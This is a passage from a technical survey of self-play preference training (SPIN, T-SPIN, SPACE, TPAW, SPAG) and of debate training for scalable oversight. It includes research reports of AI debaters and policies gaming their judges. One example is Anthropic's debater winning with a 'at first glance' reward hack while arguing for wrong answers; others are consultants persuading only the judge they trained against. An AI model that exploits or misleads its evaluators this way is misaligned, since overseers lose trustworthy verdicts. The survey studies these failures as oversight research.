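Since $\ell(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$, this is the DPO loss, with the dataset's answer as the chosen completion, the opponent's answer as the rejected one, and the opponent as the reference model. Chen and colleagues' theory also allows other decreasing convex functions in place of this logistic loss, and these give versions of SPIN that look less like DPO.

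### Why training stops

Suppose the opponent already matches the dataset exactly, so that every completion has the same probability under both. The chosen and rejected completions are then two draws from one distribution, and their labels are as good as random. Let $\Delta$ be the difference inside $\ell$ in the SPIN loss. Swapping the two completions reverses its sign, so $\Delta$ averages zero whatever the policy does. Because $\ell$ is convex,

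$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\Delta)]\;\ge\;\ell(\mathbb{E}[\Delta])=\ell(0)=\log 2.$$

A policy that stays equal to the opponent has $\Delta=0$ on every pair and reaches this minimum. Chen and colleagues also prove a converse, that if the opponent doesn't match the dataset, then for some value of $\beta$ the policy can lower the loss by moving away from the opponent. Both results assume that some setting of the weights reproduces the data distribution exactly.

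SPIN can at best produce a model that writes like its dataset, because the target never changes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Self-play in Go has no such limit, because the rules determine the winner and a better player wins more.

Supervised fine-tuning has the same optimum, so the theorem can't explain why SPIN helped where another pass of supervised fine-tuning hurt. A plausible explanation is that the rejected completions show the model specific mistakes, such as invented percentages, which the example answers alone don't.

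The theory also describes where a round would end if training ran all the way to the minimum of the logistic loss:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the first appears 80% of the time in the dataset but only 40% of the time in the model's output. One round takes the model to 80% with $\beta=1$, but only to about 49% with $\beta=5$. Chen and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ in most rounds, which makes the exponent 10, so the model would end up preferring the first answer by about 40 million to one. The next round would overshoot further in the opposite direction. Their runs didn't behave like this, presumably because the learning rate was tiny and each round ended after two passes over the data. The experiments therefore rely on stopping each round long before the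 model reaches the point that the formula describes.

### SPIN's results by round

Chen and colleagues used 50,000 prompts and ran four rounds, numbered from 0 in their paper and from 1 in the table below. From the second round on, they added the previous round's completions to the new ones, so the policy trained on 100,000 pairs from two checkpoints. With 64 pairs per update and two passes over the data, the refresh interval was about 1,560 updates in the first round and 3,125 in later ones. GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems, TruthfulQA measures how often a model repeats common falsehoods, and MMLU tests knowledge of 57 subjects. The average also includes three tests of science and common sense.

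| Round | Average of six tests | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Peak learning rate | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | | |
| 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |
| 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |
| 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |
| 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 |

More than three quarters of the total gain came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, while MMLU fell slightly. The same starting model scored 61.31 after DPO training on about 62,000 pairs rated by GPT-4. SPIN passed this score in its second round without using any ratings. Applying DPO with the rated pairs to the final SPIN model raised its score to 64.05.

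The gains shrank from 2.66 points in the first round to 0.19 in the last, which Chen and colleagues interpret as the model approaching its limit. But they also cut the learning rate to a fifth of its previous value in round 3 and raised $\beta$ fifty-fold in round 4. Both changes limit how far the policy moves, so the gains might have shrunk even if the model could still have improved substantially.

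Refreshing the opponent seems to help. When Chen and colleagues kept training on the first round's pairs, the score levelled off after about two passes and never reached round 2's score. Round 2 also had twice as many pairs, though, which may explain part of the difference.

### Two changes in one refresh

Each refresh in SPIN replaces both the source of the rejected completions and the reference model, and the two changes have different effects. New completions direct training at mistakes the model still makes. Once a model has stopped inventing commuting statistics, for example, making those made-up statistics even less likely does little to improve it.

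A new reference model resets the log-ratios in the loss to zero, so every pair starts the round at a loss of $\log 2$ again, including pairs on which the policy has already improved. The penalty for drift is also measured from the new checkpoint, so over several rounds the policy can move much farther from the starting model than it could in one.

A designer could update the reference model and the source of rejected completions separately, for example by keeping the starting model as the reference while newer checkpoints generate the rejected completions. Training for longer on the first round's pairs updates neither, so comparing it with round 2 can't separate the effects of the two updates. An ablation of T-SPIN, a later method, provides partial evidence about their separate effects.

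### The vanishing gap

As the opponent improves, its completions become harder to distinguish from the dataset's answers, and the pairs provide less training signal. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen et al., 2025) and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026), both by Yibo Wang and collaborators, treat this as SPIN's main weakness. Both consider the extreme case where the model's completion is identical to the dataset's answer. The two terms in the loss then cancel, so the loss is $\log 2$ for every policy and no longer constrains how the policy changes.

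That argument requires the two texts to be identical, which is a much stronger condition than the two distributions matching. Two good answers to one prompt usually differ in wording, even if they come from the same model. For such pairs the loss isn't constant, and the convexity argument above shows that with unlimited data it penalizes moving away from the previous checkpoint. With a finite dataset, however, the labels are close to random, and a policy that makes several passes over them can learn features that the chosen texts share only by chance.

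SPIN became unstable when the T-SPIN and SPACE groups each reran it for five rounds. In the T-SPIN experiments, its average over ten tests peaked at 41.14 in round 3 and fell to 40.62 by round 5. In the SPACE experiments, its average also peaked in round 3, at 49.33, then fell to 48.57, barely above the starting model's 48.42. A gradually closing gap can't be the whole explanation, because SPIN's GSM8K score in the SPACE experiments dropped from 38.3 to 32.9 in round 2 and then recovered to 40.3 in round 3.

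Another weakness is that the loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. Suppose training leaves the chosen completion as likely as before and lowers the log-probability of the rejected one by 4. With $\beta=1$, the loss is 0.018. The loss is the same if the chosen completion's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected one's by 5, although the policy is then only 37% as likely as before to write the chosen completion. In the SPACE experiments, Wang and colleagues found that chosen and rejected completions both lost probability in the first round of SPIN, and the gap between them widened only because the rejected ones lost it faster.

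### Adding the initial model's completions

The first of T-SPIN's two changes is to add a third completion, $y_0$, which the initial model writes once before training begins. The policy is trained to prefer the dataset's answer to the latest checkpoint's completion, and the checkpoint's completion to $y_0$. The second comparison usually remains informative even if the first stops being so. T-SPIN thus combines a snapshot opponent (the latest checkpoint) with a fixed one (the initial model).

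The second change removes the reference model. SPIN's derivation penalizes the new opponent for drifting from the old one, which is how $\pi_t$ gets into the loss. T-SPIN instead rewards the opponent for *entropy*, or randomness in its choices. The best opponent then has probabilities proportional to $e^{f/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on entropy, so the score $f$ is just $\alpha\log\pi_\theta$. The full loss is

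$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y')\big)+w\,\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y')-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_0)\big)\Big],$$

leaving out the prompt $x$ for brevity. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha=1$ and $w=0.1$, except in the first round, where $w=0$ because the latest checkpoint is still the initial model.

They dropped the reference model because SPIN scores a text by how much its probability has changed, while generation depends on the probability itself. For example, a chosen text whose log-probability rises from −100 to −95 scores higher than a rejected text whose log-probability falls from −60 to −62, even though the policy is still far more likely to write the rejected one. In nearly half of the samples in their SPIN run, the chosen text had the higher score but the lower probability.

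In theory, though, removing the reference model means that T-SPIN loses the property that made SPIN stop at the data distribution. In the earlier example of a dataset with an 80/20 split between two answers, if the opponent already matches that split, SPIN's loss is lowest when the policy stays at 80/20. The first term of T-SPIN's loss is lowest when both answers have the same probability, so it pulls the policy towards 50/50. The second term depends on what the initial model wrote and doesn't generally restore the 80/20 split.

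T-SPIN still scored better in practice. Its average rose in every round and reached 43.47, while supervised fine-tuning of the same Zephyr 7B model on four times as many examples reached 42.01. Almost 90% of the gain came from GSM8K and IFEval. The IFEval score, which measures whether a model follows explicit instructions about things like format, rose from 2.76 to 31.08.

One T-SPIN ablation is relevant to SPIN's double refresh. Without the initial model's completions, T-SPIN still takes its rejected completions from the latest checkpoint but has no reference model. This variant averaged 41.79 in round 5, between SPIN's 40.62 and the full method's 43.47. Removing the reference model may have helped a little, and adding the initial model's completions somewhat more. But SPIN's average jumped by 1.3 points between rounds 2 and 3, so the variant's 1.2-point lead over SPIN is hard to tell from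 noise. The ablation also removes the reference model rather than freezing it, so the effect of refreshing it is still unknown.

### Scoring each completion separately

SPACE keeps SPIN's opponent and changes only the loss. It uses *noise-contrastive estimation*, an older statistical method that learns a distribution by training a classifier to tell real samples from artificial ones. If half of a set of texts comes from the dataset and half from the opponent, the probability that a given text is from the dataset is $\sigma\big(\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\big)$. SPACE puts the policy in place of the unknown $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ and trains it to classify each text correctly. Writing $\rho(y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_t(y\mid x)$, the loss with equal numbers of real and generated texts is

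$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPACE}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\log\rho(y))+\log\sigma(-\log\rho(y'))\big].$$

SPACE's loss has a separate term for each completion. In the earlier example, SPIN's loss was 0.018 whether the chosen completion's log-probability stayed the same and the rejected one's fell by 4, or they fell by 1 and 5. SPACE's loss is 0.71 in the first case and 1.32 in the second, so it penalizes the drop in the chosen completion. If the two completions are identical, the loss is lowest when the policy leaves their probability unchanged, which removes the degenerate case. The chosen completions gained probability during training with SPACE.

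Wang and colleagues prove that the SPACE loss is lowest when the policy matches the data distribution, and that further rounds keep the policy there. The first result holds for any opponent checkpoint that could have generated everything in the dataset. With unlimited data and perfect training, one round against the starting model would therefore be enough, with no need to update the opponent.

Refreshing the completions still helped in practice. When the policy trained for longer on the first round's completions, its score levelled off below what it reached in round 2 with new ones. Refreshing therefore seems to matter because data and training are limited. Completions that resemble the dataset's answers may force the policy to learn finer distinctions. Generating three completions per prompt raised the first-round average from 50.18 to 51.25, but by round 3 the extra completions made no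 difference to the average.

| Round | SPIN (T-SPIN experiments) | T-SPIN | SPIN (SPACE experiments) | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 38.56 | 38.56 | 48.42 | 48.42 |
| 1 | 40.07 | 39.75 | 48.51 | 50.18 |
| 2 | 39.84 | 42.56 | 47.82 | 51.48 |
| 3 | 41.14 | 42.79 | 49.33 | 51.83 |
| 4 | 40.92 | 43.23 | 48.61 | 52.03 |
| 5 | 40.62 | 43.47 | 48.57 | 52.43 |

The two pairs of columns use different starting models and different sets of ten tests, so T-SPIN and SPACE can't be ranked against each other. The SPACE columns are more informative about opponents because both methods trained against the previous checkpoint, and changing the loss was enough to turn an unstable run into a steady one. At least some of SPIN's instability therefore comes from its loss rather than its choice of opponent.

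### A team of recent checkpoints

*Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces TPAW, which uses the last three checkpoints as opponents instead of one. Like the opponent in SPIN, each checkpoint both generates rejected completions and serves as a reference model. Each generates a third of the rejected completions but is a reference for all of the pairs, so every rejected completion contributes three losses, one for each reference. This works like a small opponent pool whose oldest member is dropped after every round.

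TPAW adjusts the loss with two weights. The first applies to chosen completions that have become less likely under the policy than under a reference model. It multiplies their log-ratio by 6, so a log-ratio of −1 counts as −6 and training pushes the policy strongly to restore the lost probability.

The second weight determines how much each of the three reference models counts. For each pair, TPAW computes the margin by which the policy favours the chosen completion relative to each reference, and gives more weight to references with smaller margins. The weights are proportional to $e^{-0.5m}$, where $m$ is the margin, so references with margins of 0, 1 and 2 get about 51%, 31% and 19% of the weight.

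After four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B, TPAW averaged 65.77 on one set of six tests and 20.84 on a harder set. SPIN averaged 64.88 and 19.60, and the starting model averaged 63.93 and 17.69. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, TPAW beat SPIN by only 0.15 points on the first set and 0.5 on the second.

To find out what the older checkpoints contributed, Li and colleagues trained the Qwen model on GSM8K's own training problems. The full method reached 56.94% accuracy, and a version with only the latest checkpoint reached 55.65%. The standard error of a GSM8K score for this model is about 1.4 points, so the 1.3-point difference could easily be due to chance. Teams of two or four also reached about 55%. Li and colleagues suggest that a larger team brings in early checkpoints whose completions are too weak to be useful, but these differences are also about the size of the noise.

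Removing the extra weight on chosen completions lowered the score by 1.5 points, about as much as removing the team of checkpoints. Without that weight, the chosen completions also kept losing probability during training, as they had under SPIN in the SPACE experiments. The evidence for giving chosen completions extra weight is therefore stronger than the evidence for using several checkpoints.

### Self-play in a word game

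In all of these methods, the opponent supplies text for comparison but never responds to the policy. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models on Adversarial Taboo, a game in which the two sides interact. The attacker knows a secret word and, without saying it first, tries to get the defender to say it unknowingly. The defender tries to work out the word and can end the game by announcing a guess, which wins if it is right and loses if it is wrong. If neither side wins within five turns, the game is a tie. A program can decide the result by checking the text for the word, so there is no need for a judge that persuasive writing could fool.

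The starting models, LLaMA-2 7B and Baichuan-2 13B, couldn't follow the rules reliably, so Cheng and colleagues first had GPT-4 play both sides of games with 30,000 words and trained the models to imitate the winners. They then used self-play, in a method they call SPAG. At the start of each epoch, the program makes a frozen copy of the policy, which plays both attacker and defender with words from a list of 50,000. The policy then trains on the finished games. Its opponent is therefore a snapshot that also plays the policy's own side. Playing all the games in advance avoids having to generate new conversations throughout training.

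Because the copy produced the moves, the update weights each one by how likely the current policy is to make it relative to the copy. A move that is now 1.5 times as likely counts 1.5 times as much. The update also multiplies by the move's *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the game went than expected from that point. This makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

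Cheng and colleagues found that negative advantages could make training unstable and damage the model's general language ability. This is probably in part because lowering the probability of one text doesn't determine which text replaces it, and the replacement may be worse. SPIN could have a similar problem, since half of its loss lowers the probability of the model's own completions. To avoid negative advantages, SPAG trains the attacker only on games the attacker won and the defender only on games the defender won. Each role's lost and tied games are left out, so the model isn't directly trained on what not to say. SPAG's loss also includes ordinary fine-tuning examples to preserve general ability.

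Over three epochs of self-play, LLaMA-2's geometric mean score on eight benchmarks rose from 50.22 after imitation to 51.69, 52.19 and 52.58. Baichuan-2's rose from 55.45 to 56.09, 56.52 and 56.75, although its MMLU score ended more than a point below the original model's. Part of the improvement comes from the ordinary examples. When Cheng and colleagues trained the imitation-trained models on more of these without self-play, the means reached 51.20 and 55.80, so the first epoch of self-play added only about 0.5 and 0.3 points. They report no matching control for the later epochs.

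LLaMA-2 did worse after self-play in two cooperative guessing games, averaging 47.79 for Twenty Questions and 48.78 for Guess My City. But competition may not be what made Adversarial Taboo useful. Guess My City covers a much narrower range of topics, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that this is why it didn't help.

The models got better at Adversarial Taboo itself. Their win rate against GPT-4 rose with each epoch, and when checkpoints played each other, attackers beat later defenders less often.

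## Debate training on self-generated preference pairs

Unlike a word game, which a program can referee, a debate needs a judge, and a model trained against a judge may learn to mislead it. In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues reported the first evidence that debate training can instead make the judge more accurate. Anthropic had trained Claude on one-turn debates with reinforcement learning in 2023 and found no significant gain. Arnesen and colleagues trained a small open model on two-turn debates, using preference pairs from its debates against itself.

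### A debate about a hidden story

The questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories, some longer than 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words). One debater defends the correct answer and the other defends the wrong answer that annotators considered the best distractor. Both can read the story, but the judge sees only the question, the two answers and the speeches, in which software marks each quotation as genuine or invalid.

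The debaters write their openings without seeing each other's, and their closing speeches after reading both openings. Neither can reply to the other's closing speech. In one debate, the question is why a family is travelling together. One copy of the model argues that they are missionaries who want to colonize new planets, and quotes a character who looks forward to having lots of babies there. The other argues that they want to make money, and quotes the grandfather's boast about his hundred million dollars. In closing, each accuses the other of misinterpreting the passage it quoted.

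The debaters are copies of a long-context version of Llama 3 8B. Arnesen and colleagues first fine-tuned this model on 2,574 debate speeches, 564 from debates between people and the rest from GPT-4 Turbo, mixed with general instruction-following examples. All later debate training starts from the resulting supervised model.

The judge is GPT-4 Turbo. Its confidence is the probability it gives to each debater's name when it announces the winner. The training labels depend on this confidence as well as on which side the judge picks, so the confidence needs to be well calibrated. Before fine-tuning, the judge was overconfident, and it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants argue for the correct answer only half the time. Fine-tuning on human verdicts from 851 debates and 760 consultancies largely fixed both problems, though about 10% of those verdicts may have been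 wrong.

### Four endings and three pairs

DPO needs two completions to the same prompt, but an ordinary debate has only one speech per side in each turn. Arnesen and colleagues get the extra speeches from *branching rollouts*. For each debate, the program picks one side as the target. The target writes two openings and the opponent writes one, which gives two versions of the debate with the same opposing speech. In each version, the target writes two closing speeches and the opponent again writes one. The judge scores the four resulting debates.

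A closing speech's score is the judge's final confidence in the target's side, and an opening's score is the average of that confidence over the two debates that contain it. If the judge's final confidences are 0.8 and 0.6 after opening A, and 0.5 and 0.3 after opening B, then opening A scores 0.7 and opening B scores 0.4. The tree yields three preference pairs: the two openings, the two closing speeches after A, and the two closing speeches after B.

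The opponent reads the openings before it writes its closing speech, so the comparison between openings A and B partly reflects which one holds up better under attack. The two closing speeches in a branch face the same opposing text, which the opponent wrote without seeing either, so in two of the three pairs the opponent never responds to the speeches being compared.

Branching takes much more computation in longer debates, because a debate with $T$ turns has $2^T$ endings and $2^T-1$ pairs, so five turns would mean 32 endings. Kenton and colleagues avoid this growth in their critique game by choosing one turn at random, sampling several versions of only that turn, and playing the game to the end once from each version.

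### Labels that record the size of a win

Where ordinary DPO labels every winner 1, Arnesen and colleagues use a *soft label*, a probability that depends on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\big(\gamma\,(C_0 - C_1)\big)$$

Here $C_0$ and $C_1$ are the scores of the two speeches, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the preference depends on the difference between the scores. The debate runs used $\gamma = 7$.

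| Pair | Scores | Ordinary label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openings A and B | 0.7 and 0.4 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Closing speeches after A | 0.8 and 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Closing speeches after B | 0.5 and 0.3 | 1 | 0.80 |
| A near-tie | 0.51 and 0.49 | 1 | 0.53 |

Training minimizes the cross-entropy between the soft label and the policy's own preference, $\sigma(\beta\log\rho(y_0)-\beta\log\rho(y_1))$, where $\rho$ is the same probability ratio as in the DPO loss. This is lowest when the two probabilities are equal, which means that

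$$\log\rho(y_0)-\log\rho(y_1)=\frac{\gamma\,(C_0-C_1)}{\beta}.$$

With the study's $\beta$ of 0.5, the right-hand side is 4.2 for the two openings. When the two sides are equal, the odds of writing A rather than B are about 67 times those under the reference model. For the near-tie, the factor is only 1.3. Ordinary DPO has no such stopping point, because raising the odds of the preferred speech always lowers the loss, even if the judge could barely tell the two speeches apart. The full loss also includes a small supervised term that raises the probability of the better speech, which helps prevent the problem seen in SPIN, where chosen completions lost probability too.

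Soft labels also limit the damage from a badly matched opponent. If the opponent is so weak that the policy's two speeches score 0.99 and 0.97, the label is again 0.53 and the pair has little effect. But a stronger opponent might have revealed a real difference between those speeches, and soft labels can't recover that information.

Arnesen and colleagues also tried computing the label from the logarithm of the judge's confidence and from its logit. The logit enlarges differences near 0 and 1, so 0.99 against 0.90 counts for more than 0.6 against 0.3, whereas it counts for less with the raw confidence. After one iteration each, the logit and logarithm versions won 71% and 67% of debates against a model trained with ordinary DPO, but only 42% and 41% against the version that used the raw confidence. Making the label reflect the size of a win helped more than the choice among the three formulas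 did.

### One refresh and a pooled dataset

Each training iteration begins with the current model debating itself. This is the supervised model in the first iteration and the model produced by that iteration in the second. The program uses 1,252 questions, makes each side the target once, and collects three pairs per tree, which gives 7,512 pairs per iteration. In the second iteration, it combines the new pairs with the old ones, shuffles all 15,024, and trains again from the supervised model.

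The opponent is therefore a snapshot that is refreshed once. At 32 pairs per update, a single pass over the data takes about 235 updates in the first iteration and 470 in the second. SPIN also reuses pairs from its previous round, but it makes the newest checkpoint the reference model. Arnesen and colleagues keep the initial policy as the reference, so refreshing the opponent changes only the data.

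The old pairs remain useful because training restarts from the supervised model. If the first iteration has taught the model to avoid a common mistake, its new debates will contain few examples of it. The restarted policy still makes that mistake, so it needs the old pairs to unlearn it. Pooling the old and new pairs also exposes the policy to two versions of the opponent, as a very small opponent pool would.

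The labels on the old pairs go out of date, however, because a later opponent can reverse a label, as in the earlier example of the misread quotation. An opening's score also depends on the closing speeches that followed it, so a promising opening may have scored badly only because the supervised model followed it up poorly. Pooling keeps these old scores. A developer could instead replay the old openings with the new model on both sides, but this would require generating and judging more debates.

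The final run restarts from the supervised model, so at its first update the speeches in the old pairs are on-policy and those in the new pairs are not, the reverse of before the restart. As the policy improves, its writing becomes more like the new pairs and less like the old ones.

The study doesn't show how much the refresh or the pooling helped, because all of its main results come from checkpoints of the final run. A comparison with the first iteration would also have been hard to interpret, since the final run had twice as many pairs and a different learning rate.

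### Gains in winning and in accuracy

Arnesen and colleagues tested the checkpoints on 433 questions whose stories did not appear in the fine-tuning transcripts. To measure judge accuracy, they had each checkpoint debate a copy of itself. They measured debating skill in cross-play, swapping the answers as Khan and colleagues did.

The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when judging the final model's debates than the supervised model's (p < 10⁻⁶). The final model also won 82.5% of its debates against the supervised model. Training used no answer key, and the judge had never trained on these debaters' speeches. Still, the accuracy gain is small, about 17 of the 433 questions, and the p-value doesn't measure how much the result would vary across repeated training runs.

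One likely reason for the gain is that the final model's speeches contained 96% more quoted words. Genuine quotations are the only evidence about the story that the judge can trust, so a debater that quotes more gives the judge more evidence to use, even if it is trained only to win.

The consultant, trained by the same method but without an opponent, developed differently. The judge sided with the supervised consultant 36% of the time and with the final one about half the time, but the judge's accuracy showed no clear trend. The final consultant used 70% fewer quotations than the supervised one (a barely significant change), and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

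Some of the consultants' new persuasiveness seems to have worked only on the judge they trained against. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the same checkpoints, its win rates for the debaters had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's, compared with only 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that what the debaters learned was less specific to the judge, though both judges are OpenAI models and may well share some biases.

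To find out where debate's advantage comes from, Arnesen and colleagues added two versions of consultancy. In *ensembled consultancy*, the judge evaluates a separate consultancy for each answer, and the program averages the results. In *double consultancy*, the judge reads both sides together, but neither consultant has seen the other's speeches. Both versions use the same trained consultants as the original. The table gives judge accuracy across all checkpoints. "Easier" questions are the 66% for which the supervised model picked the correct answer when it could choose which side to defend.

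| Protocol | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Most of the 9-point gap between single consultancy and debate comes from letting the judge read both sides together. Debate scores only 2 points higher than double consultancy, and nearly all of that difference comes from the harder questions.

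A more accurate judge also doesn't mean a more truthful model, since these debaters train to win from whichever side the program assigns them, including the wrong one. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, a co-author of the study, says the goal is to train models to be more accurate themselves, which these experiments haven't shown. He also says that researchers at DeepMind found no benefit from debate on several closed-book tests, where the debaters had no hidden text to quote.

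### How much the replies mattered

Irving and colleagues expected debate to work because each side would expose flaws in the other's argument. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence of this. They trained separate models for one-turn debates, in which neither side can reply, and the judge was just as accurate as with two turns. Either the debaters were bad at refuting each other or the judge didn't benefit from their refutations. The debate about the travelling family suggests how both could happen. When each side simply accuses the other of misreading a quotation, a judge who can't see the story has little basis for deciding who is right.

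Yet training with an opponent helped even when the opponent couldn't reply. In the one-turn setting, the judge sees one speech for each answer in both debate and double consultancy. The two differ only in training, where the judge scored a debater's speech next to an opposing one and a consultant's speech alone. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with both. From the halfway point, it was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was significant for all but the final consultancy checkpoint. A plausible explanation is that an unsupported claim is less convincing beside a speech full of quotations than on its own.

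If that is right, the opponent in this task is more a text for comparison, as in SPIN, than a debater who catches mistakes. A newer snapshot would then help mainly by quoting better evidence, and a fixed opponent that already quotes good evidence might be nearly as useful. The study provides no test of this, because the model always generated its pairs by debating its current self.

Experiments on other tasks also cast doubt on the value of long exchanges. On the code and logic problems in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference to the judge, and a single independent critique provided most of the benefit. But that critic still reads the answer it criticizes, so the result is better evidence about the value of rebuttals than about whether an opponent should respond at all.

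Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested in 2026 whether the opponent needs to get stronger. Its experiments use a much larger tree than Arnesen and colleagues' branching rollouts, with 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. For each pairing of a solution and a critique, the judge estimates the probability that the solution is correct. Arcadia then simulates training by selection, without changing any weights. This shifts the proposer towards solutions that the judge rates highly and the critic towards critiques that lower the rating.

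On programming and formal-proof problems, selecting solutions without a critic led to overfitting, in which the proposer won more often but was right less often. Adding a critic reduced the overfitting, but choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one barely changed the proposer's accuracy. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, however, and Arcadia Alignment says its method can't detect small benefits from a better critic. Selection on one problem at a time also can't produce a trick that works on the judge across many problems, which real training could teach.

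### Other pairs from debates

Much of the later work on training debaters uses reinforcement learning against a live copy of the model, but several projects still make preference pairs from debates. These projects differ mostly in how they label the pairs.

In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), several copies of a model discuss a problem, and an answer that agrees with the majority becomes the chosen completion. Across 742 problems, majority responses were correct 68.0% of the time and minority responses 28.1%. Pairing responses by the model's own confidence produced a much smaller gap, 51.5% versus 33.2%. The majority rule needs no judge, but almost a third of the majority responses were wrong, so training on them can reinforce mistakes that most of the copies share.

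*Debate, Reflect, and Distill* (2025) also builds trees from debates. When agents respond to the same problem with the same information from the previous round, a correct response becomes the chosen completion and an incorrect one becomes the rejected completion. Labeling by correctness is more reliable than using the judge's confidence, but it limits the method to problems with known answers. *InspireDebate* (2025) instead ranks debate responses with an automatic score that combines subjective and objective criteria. In *SAD*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an automatic evaluator of persuasiveness on arguments from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, using the number of likes each received. Such an evaluator could also label pairs, but its labels would reflect an argument's popularity, whereas a branching rollout scores a speech by how the rest of the debate turns out.

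In a preliminary experiment without a critic, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge pairs of mathematics solutions and asked which was better, giving the preferred solution a reward of 1 and the other 0. The policy learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge scored solutions one at a time, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than its correctness. When two solutions to the same problem are both right or both wrong, the judge can only choose between them for such reasons. In Arnesen and colleagues' debates, by contrast, the judge compares speeches for two different answers, exactly one of which is correct.

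## Debate training by reinforcement learning against a live copy

In reinforcement learning against a live copy, the policy plays a batch of debates against itself, a judge scores them, and training immediately updates the weights. Both sides then use the new weights in the next debate. Arnesen and colleagues' model, by contrast, played thousands of debates before training changed any of its weights. Anthropic trained debaters against live copies in 2023, and two groups did so on mathematics problems in 2026.

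### Anthropic's trained judge

Anthropic's run used versions of Claude 2 and the same kind of hidden-story questions that Arnesen and colleagues later used. According to *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, earlier attempts at multi-round debate had struggled because the models often failed to engage with their opponents. Each debater therefore wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. The opponent affected a debater only through the judge, which read both arguments before producing the logits that set the reward.

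Anthropic also trained the judge to predict the correct answer after reading the two arguments, using some of the 1,586 training questions. Over 50 training steps, its accuracy on 500 other questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A "blind" judge trained on the same questions without the arguments stayed at about 67%, so the judge didn't improve by learning to guess answers from the wording of the questions.

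That improvement came from the judge, not the debaters. Each figure pools debates between debaters of many strengths, and only the judge differs between figures. With the same judge, stronger debaters had no clear effect on accuracy compared with weaker ones, although training had made them better at winning.

Quotation may explain why Arnesen and colleagues later saw a gain as their debaters improved. Their final model quoted far more of the story than the supervised one, while Anthropic's debaters quoted roughly the same amount throughout training. If verified quotations are what helps a judge who can't see the story, Anthropic's debaters became more persuasive without giving the judge more evidence. The two studies also used different models and judges, so this explanation is only a guess.

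Training the judge alongside the debater also stopped one form of reward hacking. In the first experiments, with an untrained judge, the debater learned to argue for a wrong answer by granting that the right one might look correct "at first glance", then claiming that the passage supported the wrong one. The judge favored these arguments. Debating a live copy did not prevent this, perhaps because the opponent never saw the argument it was facing. But training a judge requires questions with known answers, and debate is meant for questions without them. Anthropic planned to train the judge on the first kind and freeze it for the second.

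Anthropic also found that the judge became much less accurate when one debater had a far higher Elo rating than the other, because the stronger debater could win while defending the wrong answer. This is another reason to train against a live copy, which keeps the two sides equally skilled. A snapshot or fixed opponent falls behind as the policy improves, so more of the verdicts would reflect the skill gap rather than which answer is right.

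### A critic that rejected everything

Wells and colleagues (2026) let the model choose its own answer, whereas the program in Anthropic's run assigned one to each debater. Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct played both generator and critic on the harder problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, and a frozen Llama 3.1 8B judged. In the two-turn version, the generator wrote a solution and the critic attacked it. In the four-turn version, the generator then replied and the critic spoke last. No text could be longer than 768 tokens.

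Each update used 512 games, eight on each of 64 problems. Wells and colleagues compared each player's reward only with the rewards of players in the same role on the same problem. Suppose the generator gets 1 for an accepted solution and 0 for a rejected one, and the judge accepts two of the eight solutions to a problem. The generator's average reward is 0.25, so the accepted solutions have an advantage of 0.75 and the rejected ones −0.25. The critics in those games get the opposite values, −0.75 and 0.25. The texts from both roles then update the same weights.

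If results were averaged over both roles together and the critic won 90% of games, nearly every critique would look better than average and nearly every solution worse, whatever its quality. With a separate average for each role, a solution only has to do better than other solutions to the same problem.

Accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of the game ended with accuracy between that of consultancy (here a lone generator graded by the judge) and that of training on the answer key. With a copy of Qwen as the judge, the methods' results were hard to distinguish, because that judge already separated right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly and the critic could add little.

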